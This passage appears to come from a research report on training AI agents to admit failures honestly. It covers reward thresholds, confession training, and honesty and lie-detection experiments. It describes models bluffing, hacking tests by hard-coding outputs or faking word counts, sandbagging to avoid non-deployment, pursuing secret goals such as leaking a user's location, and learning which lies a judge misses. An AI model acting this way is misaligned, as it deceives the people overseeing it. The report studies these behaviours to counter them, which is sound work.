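The researchers also found that a model could start on generous rewards and later stay honest on harsher ones. They first trained a model on harder puzzles, rewarding only valid proofs, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward ratio *r*/*b* of 1.39, at which *pr*/*b* was 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. Three runs of the improved model ended at 78 to 82 percent honest, compared with 20 to 47 percent for three runs that used the harsher reward from the start. A developer would therefore need to keep measuring the success rate during training, because the current model's rate is the one that matters.

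The models still held information about the right answer after their honesty collapsed. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to tell whether a statement follows from the facts, using one puzzle model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a problem. In ten collapsed versions of that model, the same classifier still ranked a random puzzle whose statement followed above a random one whose statement didn't 92 to 99 percent of the time, yet the models answered nearly every puzzle as if the statement followed. The researchers take this as evidence that the models were bluffing and could still tell the cases apart.

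### The dip above the threshold

In runs just above the threshold, honesty fell at first, even though it already earned more reward. Before training, the coder model labeled 66 percent of buggy functions as buggy. At a ratio of 1.25, that share fell to 26 percent after ten steps and to zero after thirty, then rose to 39 percent by step 100.

The functions that really were correct caused this. Training rewards the answer "correct" on those functions, which also makes the model more likely to give that answer as a bluff on buggy ones. For honesty to rise immediately, the reward for a proven bug has to outweigh this effect too.

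Bottman and Oblomkov express the condition as

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*

Here *p̃* is the success rate weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both answers, since it can't learn which answer to prefer from a group of identical ones. *κ* measures how strongly training on correct functions affects the model's answers on buggy ones, relative to training on buggy functions. For the coder, the correct functions carried 1.04 times as much weight as the buggy ones, and an adjustment on a correct function affected buggy ones 0.89 times as strongly as an adjustment on another buggy function. Multiplying these gives a *κ* of about 0.92. Because *p̃* was lower than the plain success rate, honesty would rise from the start only at a *pr*/*b* of about 2.1.

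The pull fades as the model settles on one answer for correct functions. After that, whether honesty recovers depends on how *pr* compares with *b*, provided the model still makes some honest attempts.

The researchers checked this by training the coder on buggy functions alone, again at 1.25. The dip disappeared, and after ten steps the model labeled 92 percent of buggy functions as buggy. But by step 30 it was labeling every correct function as buggy too. A developer who trained an agent to report failures using only failed tasks would similarly risk teaching it to report failure on tasks it had done correctly.

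### Paying too much for the honest answer

A higher reward for proving bugs can also lead models to flag correct functions. At a ratio of 3, both code models found most of the bugs but called about half of the correct functions buggy.

| Ratio *pr*/*b* | Coder: buggy functions called buggy | Coder: correct functions called correct | Phi-3.5: buggy functions called buggy | Phi-3.5: correct functions called correct |
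|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Averaged across the two kinds of function, the coder's accuracy was 73 percent before training, about 77 percent at a ratio of 2, and 69 percent at a ratio of 3. A developer who looked only at how many bugs the coder reported would have chosen the ratio of 3 and made the coder less accurate than it was before training.

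These false alarms never earned the model any reward, because no counterexample can work on a correct function, whereas calling the function correct earned *b*. The model still made them because training on buggy functions made it more likely to answer "buggy" for every function. The upper limit in the invented example concerns an agent that gives up because doing so increases its reward. Here, setting the reward for reporting bugs too high caused false reports even where they reduced the model's reward.

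Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted from measurements on the starting models that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. The results at ratios of 2 and 3 agree with the prediction, but they trained each code model only once at each ratio. On the puzzles, they saw at most a small effect, even at 3. Their models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, so a developer can't assume a ratio of 2 would suit a large agent with a different task.

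### Scoring "I don't know"

Saying "I don't know" is a simple kind of admission, and many tests of language models give no credit for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software and checks whether the repair passes a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" might still score lower under its scoring guide than an answer containing invented facts.

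If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers, as some national exams do, and giving zero for "I don't know". The test's instructions would state a confidence threshold *t*, and each mistake would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering would raise the expected score exactly when the model's confidence is above *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would then lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95 percent sure would gain half a point.

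They want the instructions to state the threshold because the right amount of caution depends on the task. A wrong guess in a quiz matters less than a wrong dose in a prescription. A stated threshold lets one model adjust to each test. Otherwise, a cautious model does better on some tests and a bold one on others. In a later version of the argument, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again trace part of the problem to evaluations that reward only accuracy.

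The proposed deductions work as intended only if the grader recognises wrong answers. Suppose it marks half of them as correct. With a deduction of 1, a wrong answer then scores zero on average, the same as "I don't know", so the model does better by guessing however unsure it is. With a deduction of 9, it does better by answering when its confidence is above 80 percent, instead of 90. Kalai and colleagues note that four of the ten tests use a language model as grader, which may occasionally mark a bluff as correct. A grader may miss far more errors in an agent's long report.

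The mathematics task in *Honesty Is a Race* tested what such deductions do in training. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. A program checked every answer against the solution, but nobody checked "I don't know", so a model could say it on problems it could solve. In the code task, by contrast, the honest answer needed proof and the bluff went unchecked.

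The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 70.1 percent of its answers right before training. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Share of problems on which the model said "I don't know" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
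| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.93, the model's accuracy when it answered soon passed 75 percent, so answering became worthwhile. At 9.38, accuracy in the two runs reached only 80 and 77 percent before the models stopped answering, short of the 90 percent needed to make answering worthwhile. They then said "I don't know" even on problems the original model had solved in all eight of its attempts. By the same reasoning as for exams, the models should have kept answering those problems and abstained on the rest, but training taught them to abstain on nearly everything.

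That penalty is close to the 9 points that Kalai and colleagues proposed for a confidence threshold of 0.9. Their proposal was for tests that state the threshold in the instructions, whereas this experiment told the model only that it could say "I don't know" if unsure. A penalty that is reasonable in a test can be far too high for training a model that isn't yet good at the task.

More moderate rewards have had better results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested different rewards for "I don't know" on several models and datasets, and concluded that moderate rewards can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

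### How a model learns to give up

A model can get stuck giving up on a task it could learn to do. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to find its way through mazes. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. As a fallback, the network could walk to a safe square near the start, which was much easier to reach and was the equivalent of stopping and admitting failure.

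With a reward of 0.4 for the safe square, two standard training methods soon produced networks that went there every time. With one of those methods, the same thing happened at rewards of 0.3 and above. At 0.2, the network still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 it hardly ever used the safe square. Every maze had a route to the goal, so a network that always went to the safe square was giving up on solvable mazes.

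Arora and colleagues found that training worked better when the reward for the safe square was lower than the network's current success rate. If the network has a 10 percent chance of reaching the goal, that reward must be below 0.1. This limit is stricter than the one in the invented example because a network that has hit a wall can't go back to the safe square, while the agent in the example could try, fail and still collect the reward for admitting it. Developers therefore have more room in setting the reward when an agent can safely report failure after trying than when a failed attempt does irreversible damage, such as deleting a database.

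The habit is hard to reverse because, as with the arithmetic puzzles, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score the same. If it gives up 99 percent of the time, it will give up on all of its attempts in a group of eight about 92 percent of the time. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome approaches certainty.

Their remedy changes what training maximises. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which is the probability of success plus the fallback reward *c* times the probability of falling back. They instead maximise

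(1 − *c*) log *P*(success) + *c* log *P*(no error)

where "no error" means that the model either succeeds or falls back. The logarithm of a probability drops without limit as the probability approaches zero. Raising the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent therefore counts as much as raising it from 40 to 80 percent, which keeps pushing a model that has almost stopped trying.

On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way gave wrong answers 8.9 percent of the time at its most cautious setting and 79.1 percent at its boldest. Its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower at the cautious setting. That is a good exchange, since it removed about 23 wrong answers for each correct one lost. But the bold setting solved at most 20.9 percent of the problems, so the cautious setting lost at least about 15 percent of the correct answers.

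In the game Minesweeper, rewarding the fallback also improved success. A model that could earn part of the reward for avoiding every mine without clearing the whole board won 77.4 percent of games and hit a mine in 6 percent. A model without that option won 67.4 percent and hit a mine in 17 percent. The ordinary training method with the same fallback reward produced a model that never won and never hit a mine.

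These results suggest that excessive rewards are less of a fixed barrier than they seemed, since a better training method can work with rewards that would make an ordinary one fail. The results don't address concealment, because the researchers knew the outcome of every maze, problem and game. The researchers also didn't test coding agents or other long tasks, citing limited computing resources.

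### Training on impossible tasks

If a developer gives an agent an impossible task, the developer knows in advance that any claim of full success is false. The detection probability is then 1, so an admission only has to score higher than a caught lie. Rewarding the agent for giving up doesn't discourage useful effort, because no amount of effort could have completed the task.

Adding impossible tasks could also change what the agent does on ordinary tasks if it can't tell the two apart. In the invented example with a detection probability of 0.2, suppose the developer adds 50 impossible tasks to 100 ordinary ones. The agent completes 10 ordinary tasks and fails at 90, and if it claimed success on those 90, the check would catch 18 of the claims. The check would also catch all 50 false claims on the impossible tasks, for a total of 68 out of 140 false claims. The lower limit on the score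 for an admitted failure drops from 0.6 to about 0.03. The upper limit drops from 0.5 to 0.25, because the agent now succeeds in only 10 tasks out of 150. A score of 0.1 or 0.2 would now work, whereas no score did before.

This benefit disappears if the agent learns to recognise the impossible tasks, because it can then admit failure on those and keep concealing it on the rest, where the check still catches only one false claim in five. The impossible tasks therefore need to look like ordinary ones.

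OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training of this kind. OpenAI gave its gpt-5-thinking model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. It chose three settings in which earlier models had often been deceptive:

- coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, such as missing network access or far too much work
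- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or made to return errors
- requests with something essential missing, such as a question about an image that was not there

OpenAI then compared the model with o3, its predecessor.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks | 17% | 47% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 11% | 61% |
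| Deceptive responses, missing images | 9% | 87% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained (AbstentionBench) | 53% | 44% |

The results are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding admissions. The two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI did not report results for a version of gpt-5-thinking trained without these tasks. The largest improvements came in tests that closely resembled the training settings. On AbstentionBench, which covers a broader range of unanswerable questions, the improvement was only 9 percentage points.

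OpenAI also looked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 2.1 percent of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 4.8 percent from o3. On an internal test set, about a fifth of the responses the monitor flagged were not deceptive. The comparison still suggests that the improvement extended beyond the artificial tasks, although some deception remained.

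Other forms of deception may need their own tests. When OpenAI repeated the deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added tests for two behaviours it had previously found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Neither closely resembles the three settings OpenAI used to train gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI's account of this training doesn't give the size of the reward for an admission or the rate of false admissions on tasks the model could have completed. Without that rate, readers can't rule out that part of the drop in deception came from the model giving up too easily. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent correctly and o3 54 percent, so gpt-5-thinking had not become more honest there by refusing questions it could answer. That result doesn't show whether it gives up too soon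 on long coding tasks.

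## Can an agent's report be rewarded separately from its work?

On hard tasks with weak checks, a single combined score may be unable to discourage both concealment and giving up. OpenAI has tried scoring the report separately. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model first does its task and receives the usual reward for its answer. It then writes a confession, which a judge model scores only for honesty. The model keeps the reward for its answer whatever it confesses.

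### Two outputs and two scores

After the model has answered, a system message prompts it for the confession. The model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, including any the user only implied, and explains whether its answer met each one. It then lists the uncertainties and judgement calls it faced.

The judge doesn't need the right answer to the task, so OpenAI can add confessions to its ordinary training tasks without building special ones where it already knows what went wrong.

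Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task passes the tests 10 percent of the time, while a hack, meaning code written to pass the tests without doing the job, passes 50 percent of the time. Suppose also that the judge accepts 90 percent of honest confessions and 50 percent of false ones, and that each output can earn a reward of 1.

| What the model does | Average answer reward | Average confession reward | Total |
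|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up and says so | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Makes an honest attempt and reports the result truthfully | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hacks the tests and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hacks the tests and admits it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

An honest attempt scores higher than giving up here, even after subtracting 0.05 for the effort, because both earn the same reward for an honest confession and only the attempt can pass the tests. The reward for an admission therefore no longer needs an upper limit. Unlike outcome-only training, this setup also doesn't apply a failed answer's low score to the words that admit the failure.

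But in the table, the model gets the highest reward when it hacks the tests and admits it. Confession training rewards the model for reporting the hack without discouraging the hack itself. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions reveal misbehaviour after the fact and don't prevent it. To reduce hacking, the developer would have to act on the reports, for instance by repairing the tests the model exploited.

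### Why honesty may be the easier way to score

A model that can fool the judge of its answers might also fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that the model has less to gain from trying to fool the second judge, not that this judge is harder to fool.

In the coding example, hacking earns more reward on average because it works 50 percent of the time, while an honest solution works only 10 percent. Admitting the hack can be easy even when the task was nearly impossible, since the model can show how it got past the tests. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average when the judge can verify it more than half the time.

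An admission is also easier to check than a denial. If an agent reports that it hard-coded the expected output on line 40, a judge only has to look at that line, whereas checking a claim that the code meets every requirement means searching for every way it might not.

By this reasoning, a model is most likely to be honest when its cheating is blatant and it knows about it. Rewarding honesty cannot make a model report a mistake it hasn't noticed, and Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had broken it on purpose.

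### The word-count experiment

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge for both outputs. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter that alternated between 12 and 18. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write the required number after each sentence, for example "(12)", whether or not the sentence had that many words.

As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the answers that broke the word limits. Gabriel Wu, who co-wrote the essay, says it caught about half of them at the start. The same weak judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly 100 percent of its violations. In its confession about the letter, the model said it had labelled the sentences with the right numbers but still missed the word counts.

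This shows that a judge too weak to grade an agent's work can still be good enough to train the agent to report on it honestly. The judge could not count reliably, but it could confirm a miscount once the confession identified one.

The experiment did not include a comparison model that learned the same hack without confession training. Wu expected such a model to confess much less accurately. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who works on honesty training, expected its confessions to stay about as accurate or even improve, because in his unpublished experiments models that learned to hack had not become worse at recognising hacks. If he is right, some of the rise to nearly 100 percent was not caused by rewarding honesty.

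### Confessions before and after training

After readers asked how much the training had contributed, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after training, using an improved version of the method. They gave the model tests unlike its training tasks, each designed to reveal one kind of bad behaviour. A separate judge sorted the confessions by whether the model gave the behaviour as the reason it failed an objective, mentioned it elsewhere, was unsure about it, left it out or denied it.

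Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most of its confessions were already correct. But when it had behaved badly, the trained model was much more likely to say that it had failed an objective, whereas the untrained model had often said it was unsure. A clear statement of failure is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept an agent's work.

A model that confesses to more things can also confess to things that never happened. Wu said false admissions rose slightly on some tests. He also said the training judge tended to favor longer confessions, which may have taught the model to write more and so mention more possible faults.

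On one test the trained model appeared to do worse, with fewer of its confessions counting as full admissions than before training. In this test, the model was told that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent, which gave it a reason to underperform deliberately. When the researchers read the confessions that fell short, they found that the model had usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but had not said that it did so to avoid crossing the limit.

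If an agent admits that its answers were wrong, the user knows to redo that piece of work, but if it also admits that the errors were deliberate, the user has a reason to distrust everything else it produced. Boaz Barak, the essay's first author, agreed with a critic that confessions are better at eliciting what a model did than why. To find out why, a researcher would usually have to run the same test without the threat and see whether the score changed.

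A developer can also look for the reason in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the confessions alongside this reasoning or in place of it. In many tests the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, and in some the confessions helped. Several of those tests checked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which the confession format doesn't cover. The reasoning may also reveal problems that the developer didn't think to ask about in the confession. But OpenAI found that confessions work even for models that write no reasoning.

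### More honest, or more thorough?

Marks doubts that confession training made the model more honest. OpenAI examined the trained model's incorrect confessions and found none in which it intentionally left something out, but Wu then reported that the same analysis of the model before training had also found none. If the untrained model wasn't hiding anything, training can't have made it stop. Marks concluded that the trained model was probably checking its work more thoroughly.

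He also pointed out that the tests encouraged bad behaviour in the answer but did not clearly pressure the model, GPT-5-Thinking, to lie about it afterwards. Barak accepted this and agreed that the model already confessed well without being trained to, but he maintained that the trained confessions were better and more precise.

Marks at first suspected that the model was only learning the judge's tastes. He dropped this explanation after Wu described how OpenAI measured the improvement. In training, the judge scored confessions for general accuracy, while in testing, a judge with different instructions looked for one specific behaviour. Wu accepted that greater thoroughness might explain the gain, but did not rule out an improvement in honesty. He added that trying harder to find the truth is close to honesty for most purposes.

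Many ordinary failures are oversights. An agent that reports a full review after overlooking three files needs to check its work more carefully, and confession training may help with that. The results don't show that it would help with an agent that knows it has deleted a database and has a reason to hide it.

### Training models that do lie

Other researchers have tested self-report training on models that lie when questioned. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a simple factual question, correctly half the time and falsely the other half, and then truthfully told the user whether its answer was right.

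They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden goal and told it to keep the goal secret. In one task, it had to book travel for a group of visitors while choosing only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more. In another, it organised a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside email address.

Before the training, the model always denied having a hidden goal. Afterwards it almost always admitted to one, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1 percent of cases where it had none. Further questions recovered 28 to 100 percent of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none before. The model still pursued its hidden goals as successfully as before, so here too the training changed only its reports.

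The result depended on training the model to give false answers as well as to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained it only to admit false answers they had written for it, the model revealed no details of its hidden goals on any task. GPT-4.1 already identified its false answers correctly 99 percent of the time, so that training had little dishonesty to correct. Training it only to give false answers lowered this to 72 percent, which left more dishonesty for admission training to correct. Marks concludes that training on honest reports improves honesty only in situations where the model would otherwise have lied, which is also why he doubts that OpenAI's ordinary training tasks would improve honesty.

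A second experiment used questions so hard that the model answered wrongly in all ten attempts, usually repeating the same wrong answer. Training it to call those answers false, which they were, removed most of the benefit, while training it to call them true, as it apparently believed they were, restored much of it. The benefit seems to depend on whether the model reports its own belief. A developer that penalizes an agent for failing to admit a bug it never noticed may therefore teach it little about honesty.

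Some of the admissions may have another explanation. Li and colleagues had told the model to keep its goal secret, so it could confess only by disobeying. When a user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, the model followed the developer's 61 percent of the time after training, down from 72 percent before. The researchers think this decline in obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

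*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, including Marks, 2025) used a broader set of dishonest models. In three of its five settings, the model had been specially trained to lie or conceal something, such as a hidden goal or the fact that it was following a coded instruction. The other two used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 without extra training, in situations where it often gave false answers.

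The researchers trained these models on examples unrelated to the tests. In one, a developer has told an automotive assistant to play down safety problems. The assistant tells a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal, but when the driver asks whether that was honest, it admits that the advice was dangerous. This training raised the average share of honest responses from 27 to 52 percent, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65 percent. Training on code or web text did much less, so the improvement did not come simply from further training weakening the models' ability to lie.

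Combining the training and the prompt raised honesty to about 80 percent or more in three of the settings. The model with a hidden goal improved least, and it is the closest of the five to a model that conceals its own intentions.

Some of these models may not have been lying in the first place. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about one of their models, which had learned to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When they had it continue the conversation in the user's voice, it called 77 percent of its wrong solutions wrong, but also 40 percent of its correct ones. Some of the apparent return to honesty in that setting could be a confused model recovering its mathematical skill.

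### A channel reserved for the truth

Confessions could work in a way that general honesty training doesn't. The model might learn to treat the confession as a separate channel where lying is never rewarded, even if it sometimes lies in its answers. The essay compares the confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

Wang and colleagues tried to create such a channel. They marked certain questions with a special tag and trained models to answer them truthfully inside matching tags. To make the channel more distinct, they had the models write there in the third person, in a formal style with drawings made of punctuation marks. They also trained a model to lie in its normal answers to questions it answered truthfully inside the tags.

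None of these versions did better than training the model to be honest in general and adding the tags only when testing it. The models still sometimes lied inside the tags, and those trained to tell the truth inside the tags also became more honest outside them.

Barak thinks OpenAI's results challenge this conclusion. The two methods differ in a way that could matter. Wang and colleagues trained their models to imitate written examples, while OpenAI rewarded confessions alongside the model's ordinary work. Marks remains optimistic that a separate channel is possible, because models often write things in their chain of thought that they would not say in an answer. He suggested testing this by having the model confess in an ordinary reply to a user's follow-up question. If it confesses just as well there, the special format isn't what makes the method work.

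*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates reporting from work by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra numerical settings that the developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model works and on when it reports, so training the adapter cannot change how the model does its job. Confession training, by contrast, adjusts the same settings that the model uses for its work, so it could in theory make that work worse.

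Using one model for both also has an advantage, because the model still has access to the internal computations behind its answer while it writes its confession. A test by Li and colleagues gives some indication of how much this access helps. They had their trained model answer questions about work that the original GPT-4.1 had done. It detected hidden goals almost as well as when it reported on its own work, but it recovered fewer of the details. Innocent cover stories also misled it, though it had resisted them in three of the four tasks when the work was its own.

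### Lies that the judge misses

The argument for confessions rests on how often a false confession succeeds compared with an honest one, and both rates depend on how subtle the misbehaviour is. One critic of the essay imagined a model that has tampered with a measurement in a complicated way. If it says nothing about this, the judge has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing. If it explains what it did, there is a 5 percent chance that the judge won't understand and will mark the confession as inaccurate. The model is then rewarded 99.9 percent of the time for staying silent and 95 percent of the time for being honest, so it does best to admit some minor faults and leave out the tampering.

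Barak replied that OpenAI was adding a heavy penalty for leaving tampering out of a confession. With the critic's numbers, the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the ordinary reward. A penalty that large could push innocent models into false admissions if the judge sometimes suspected them.

The critic proposed a bonus for the most serious fault that a model truthfully admits. In the same example, a bonus of just over 5 percent of the reward would be enough, because the judge usually understands the explanation. For tampering that the judge understands only one time in five, the bonus would have to be about four times the reward.

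Other critics argued more generally that a model could learn to report what the judge would conclude instead of what is true. Training rewards both habits equally when the judge is right, but rewards predicting the judge more when the judge is wrong. A capable model that predicts the judge well could therefore learn which lies the judge misses. A confession that everything went well would then be as hard to check as the work itself.

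Barak answers that the model would have to predict the judge almost perfectly. If it sometimes gets this wrong, admitting the fault and supplying the evidence is safer. OpenAI was therefore exploring whether to give the judge more computing time than the model it judges. That advantage may shrink as models improve. Some models already reason about their grading or reward in their chain of thought, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this "metagaming".

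Research on lie detectors gives mixed evidence about how much a better judge would help. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can reduce deception if three conditions hold. The detector must catch a high share of lies, the model must learn from a fixed set of answers instead of its own latest attempts, and a strong penalty must keep the model close to its starting behaviour. Otherwise, the model may learn to evade the detector. Confession training doesn't meet the second condition because the model learns from its own attempts.

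Building a specialised judge may not help much either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by openly available models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat models that were only told to look for lies, and larger models without the training often did better. This gives some support to OpenAI's plan to put more computing power into the judge.

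Users could also exploit confessions. A model that has learned to disclose what it is holding back might do so for anyone who imitates the request. One participant in a hacking competition reported using a similar trick on more than 20 models. He told them that the user would see only one part of the output, and they put the restricted information in another. Barak said that OpenAI would have to train models to accept confession requests only from the system message. He described the published work as a proof of concept that needed more study before deployment. His remarks date from the debate over the January essay, so they don't show whether OpenAI uses confessions in newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

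### Checking reports against the record

A judge that can read a coding agent's log doesn't have to rely on how convincing the agent's report is. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37 percent of coding agents' reports. They propose that developers check each claim against the log and score the report separately from the task.

One of their cases shows why the two scores should differ. An agent reported that it had added a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places on a website. In one of those places, it had only loaded the supporting code, and no tooltip would appear. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring method on three versions of a report about the same work. In this case, the first would claim all seven places, the second would claim six and name the missing one, and the third would withdraw the claim altogether. All three should get the same task score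 because the code is the same, but the second should get the highest report score. A judge that only penalized false claims would rate the third as highly as the second, and agents could learn to report as little as possible.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that could supply such scores. It uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. On 2,356 claims the researchers had labelled, it found 87 percent of the unfaithful ones, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, the figures were 60 and 79 percent.

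Some of the detector's false alarms came from too strict a standard of proof. For example, an agent ran a command that normally creates a certain file, then reported that the file existed. The detector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. If a developer used these scores as a reward, agents might hedge well-founded claims or run unnecessary checks.

They might also learn to exploit the 13 percent of unfaithful claims that it misses. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model had to predict what software tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. A log makes this harder because an assurance that contradicts the recorded output is easy to spot, but many claims go beyond what the log records. No one has yet tested whether training on claim-by-claim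 scores would make coding agents' reports more faithful or make the agents worse at their tasks.

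## Which features of the human regimes carry over to agent training?

Seven features of the human regimes may have counterparts in agent training. Developers have already built versions of some, but copying others could discourage the admissions developers most want.

| Feature | What it does for people | Counterpart in training | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real chance of detection without a report | Makes silence risky | Checks that catch some concealed failures and lower their reward | Partly: OpenAI trained on impossible tasks, but published no comparison that isolates the effect |
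| A benefit known in advance | Lets a violator compare reporting with silence | A consistent reward for admissions, or a rule stated in the prompt | Researchers have varied rewards in training, but have mostly tried stated rules on agents they did not train |
| A deadline | Stops violators waiting to see whether an inspector calls | A lower reward for a late admission | Confession training does not test it, because the model reports at once |
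| A recipient separate from the punisher | Reduces fear of reporting | A separate score or a separate reporting module | Partly: confessions have a separate score, but the same developer controls both |
| Exclusion of deliberate violations | Keeps immunity from becoming a licence | No reward for admitting an intentional shortcut | Confession training does the opposite |
| Surrender of gains | Stops violators profiting from what they report | Cancelling the task reward after an admitted shortcut | Confession training does the opposite |
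| Reward for being first | Makes partners distrust each other | Immunity for the first agent in a group to report | Researchers have tried it with agents they prompted but did not train |

### Detection, timing and the recipient

The need for detection carries over most directly, and a developer has tools that an antitrust authority lacks. The developer can log everything an agent does, rerun the same task from a saved copy, and set tasks whose outcome it already knows.

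Deadlines matter less in confession training, because the model must report immediately after its answer and cannot wait to see whether anyone notices a problem. They could matter more in long jobs. If an agent overwrites the wrong file at step 10 of a 200-step job and says so at once, the user can restore the file before later work depends on it. The developer might therefore score an admission at 0.5 if it comes within a few steps of the mistake, and at 0.2 if it comes in the final report.

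If concealing a mistake scores 0.3 on average, a late admission would have to score more than that. Otherwise an agent that missed the early window does better to say nothing, like a company whose directors have known about a cartel for a year. The developer would also need to start the clock when the agent could first have noticed the mistake, as the FAA does for pilots. A log makes this easier, since it records when an error message appeared.

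A separate recipient for reports is harder to copy in agent training. Pilots' reports go to NASA because pilots feared reporting to the FAA, but an AI developer both scores the model's work and receives its confession. The model is protected because confessing does not lower the reward for its answer. This protection is closer to the sanction waiver than to NASA's independence. *Split Personality Training* puts the reporter in a separate adapter, but the developer still controls both the adapter and the model that does the work.

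### Deliberate violations

The FAA waives a penalty only for inadvertent violations. Antitrust leniency and the Justice Department's policy also cover deliberate ones, since cartels and bribes are usually deliberate. Confession training is closer to those two regimes, because a developer most wants to hear about deliberate shortcuts.

Copying the aviation rule could make confessions less honest. Suppose a coding agent writes the expected test outputs directly into its program, and the judge rewards admissions of mistakes but not of deliberate shortcuts. The agent would score best by admitting that the outputs are there but calling them leftover debugging code. The judge could check the code but couldn't easily check why the agent wrote it.

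Confessions already reveal less about motives than about actions, as in OpenAI's test of deliberate underperformance. If a judge gave no credit for admitting intent, training would further encourage models to leave it out.

The aviation rule is meant to discourage deliberate violations. Agent training still needs something that does this, because confession training rewards an agent for admitting a violation, which doesn't discourage it from committing one.

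### Letting the model keep its reward

A company that receives a declination has to give up its profit from the crime, but a model that cheats and confesses keeps the reward for its answer, which Barak and colleagues identify as a difference from a real tip line. Training may therefore still reinforce the cheating.

The earlier coding example shows why the obvious remedy, cancelling the answer's reward when the model admits a shortcut, can fail. In that example, honest work passes the tests 10 percent of the time and a hack passes 50 percent of the time. The table gives the average total reward under three rules, with the same judge, which accepts 90 percent of honest confessions and 50 percent of false ones.

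| What the model does | Keeps the answer reward | Loses it after admitting a hack | Loses it after admitting a hack, or if the judge rejects the confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt and reports truthfully | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Hacks the tests and admits it | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hacks the tests and denies it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

If a model loses the answer reward only when it admits a hack, it earns more by denying the hack than by admitting it. A company faces the same choice when reporting a violation would mean giving up a profit that prosecutors might never find. Training can solve this problem by also taking the answer reward away when the judge rejects the model's confession, and the model then earns the most by working honestly.

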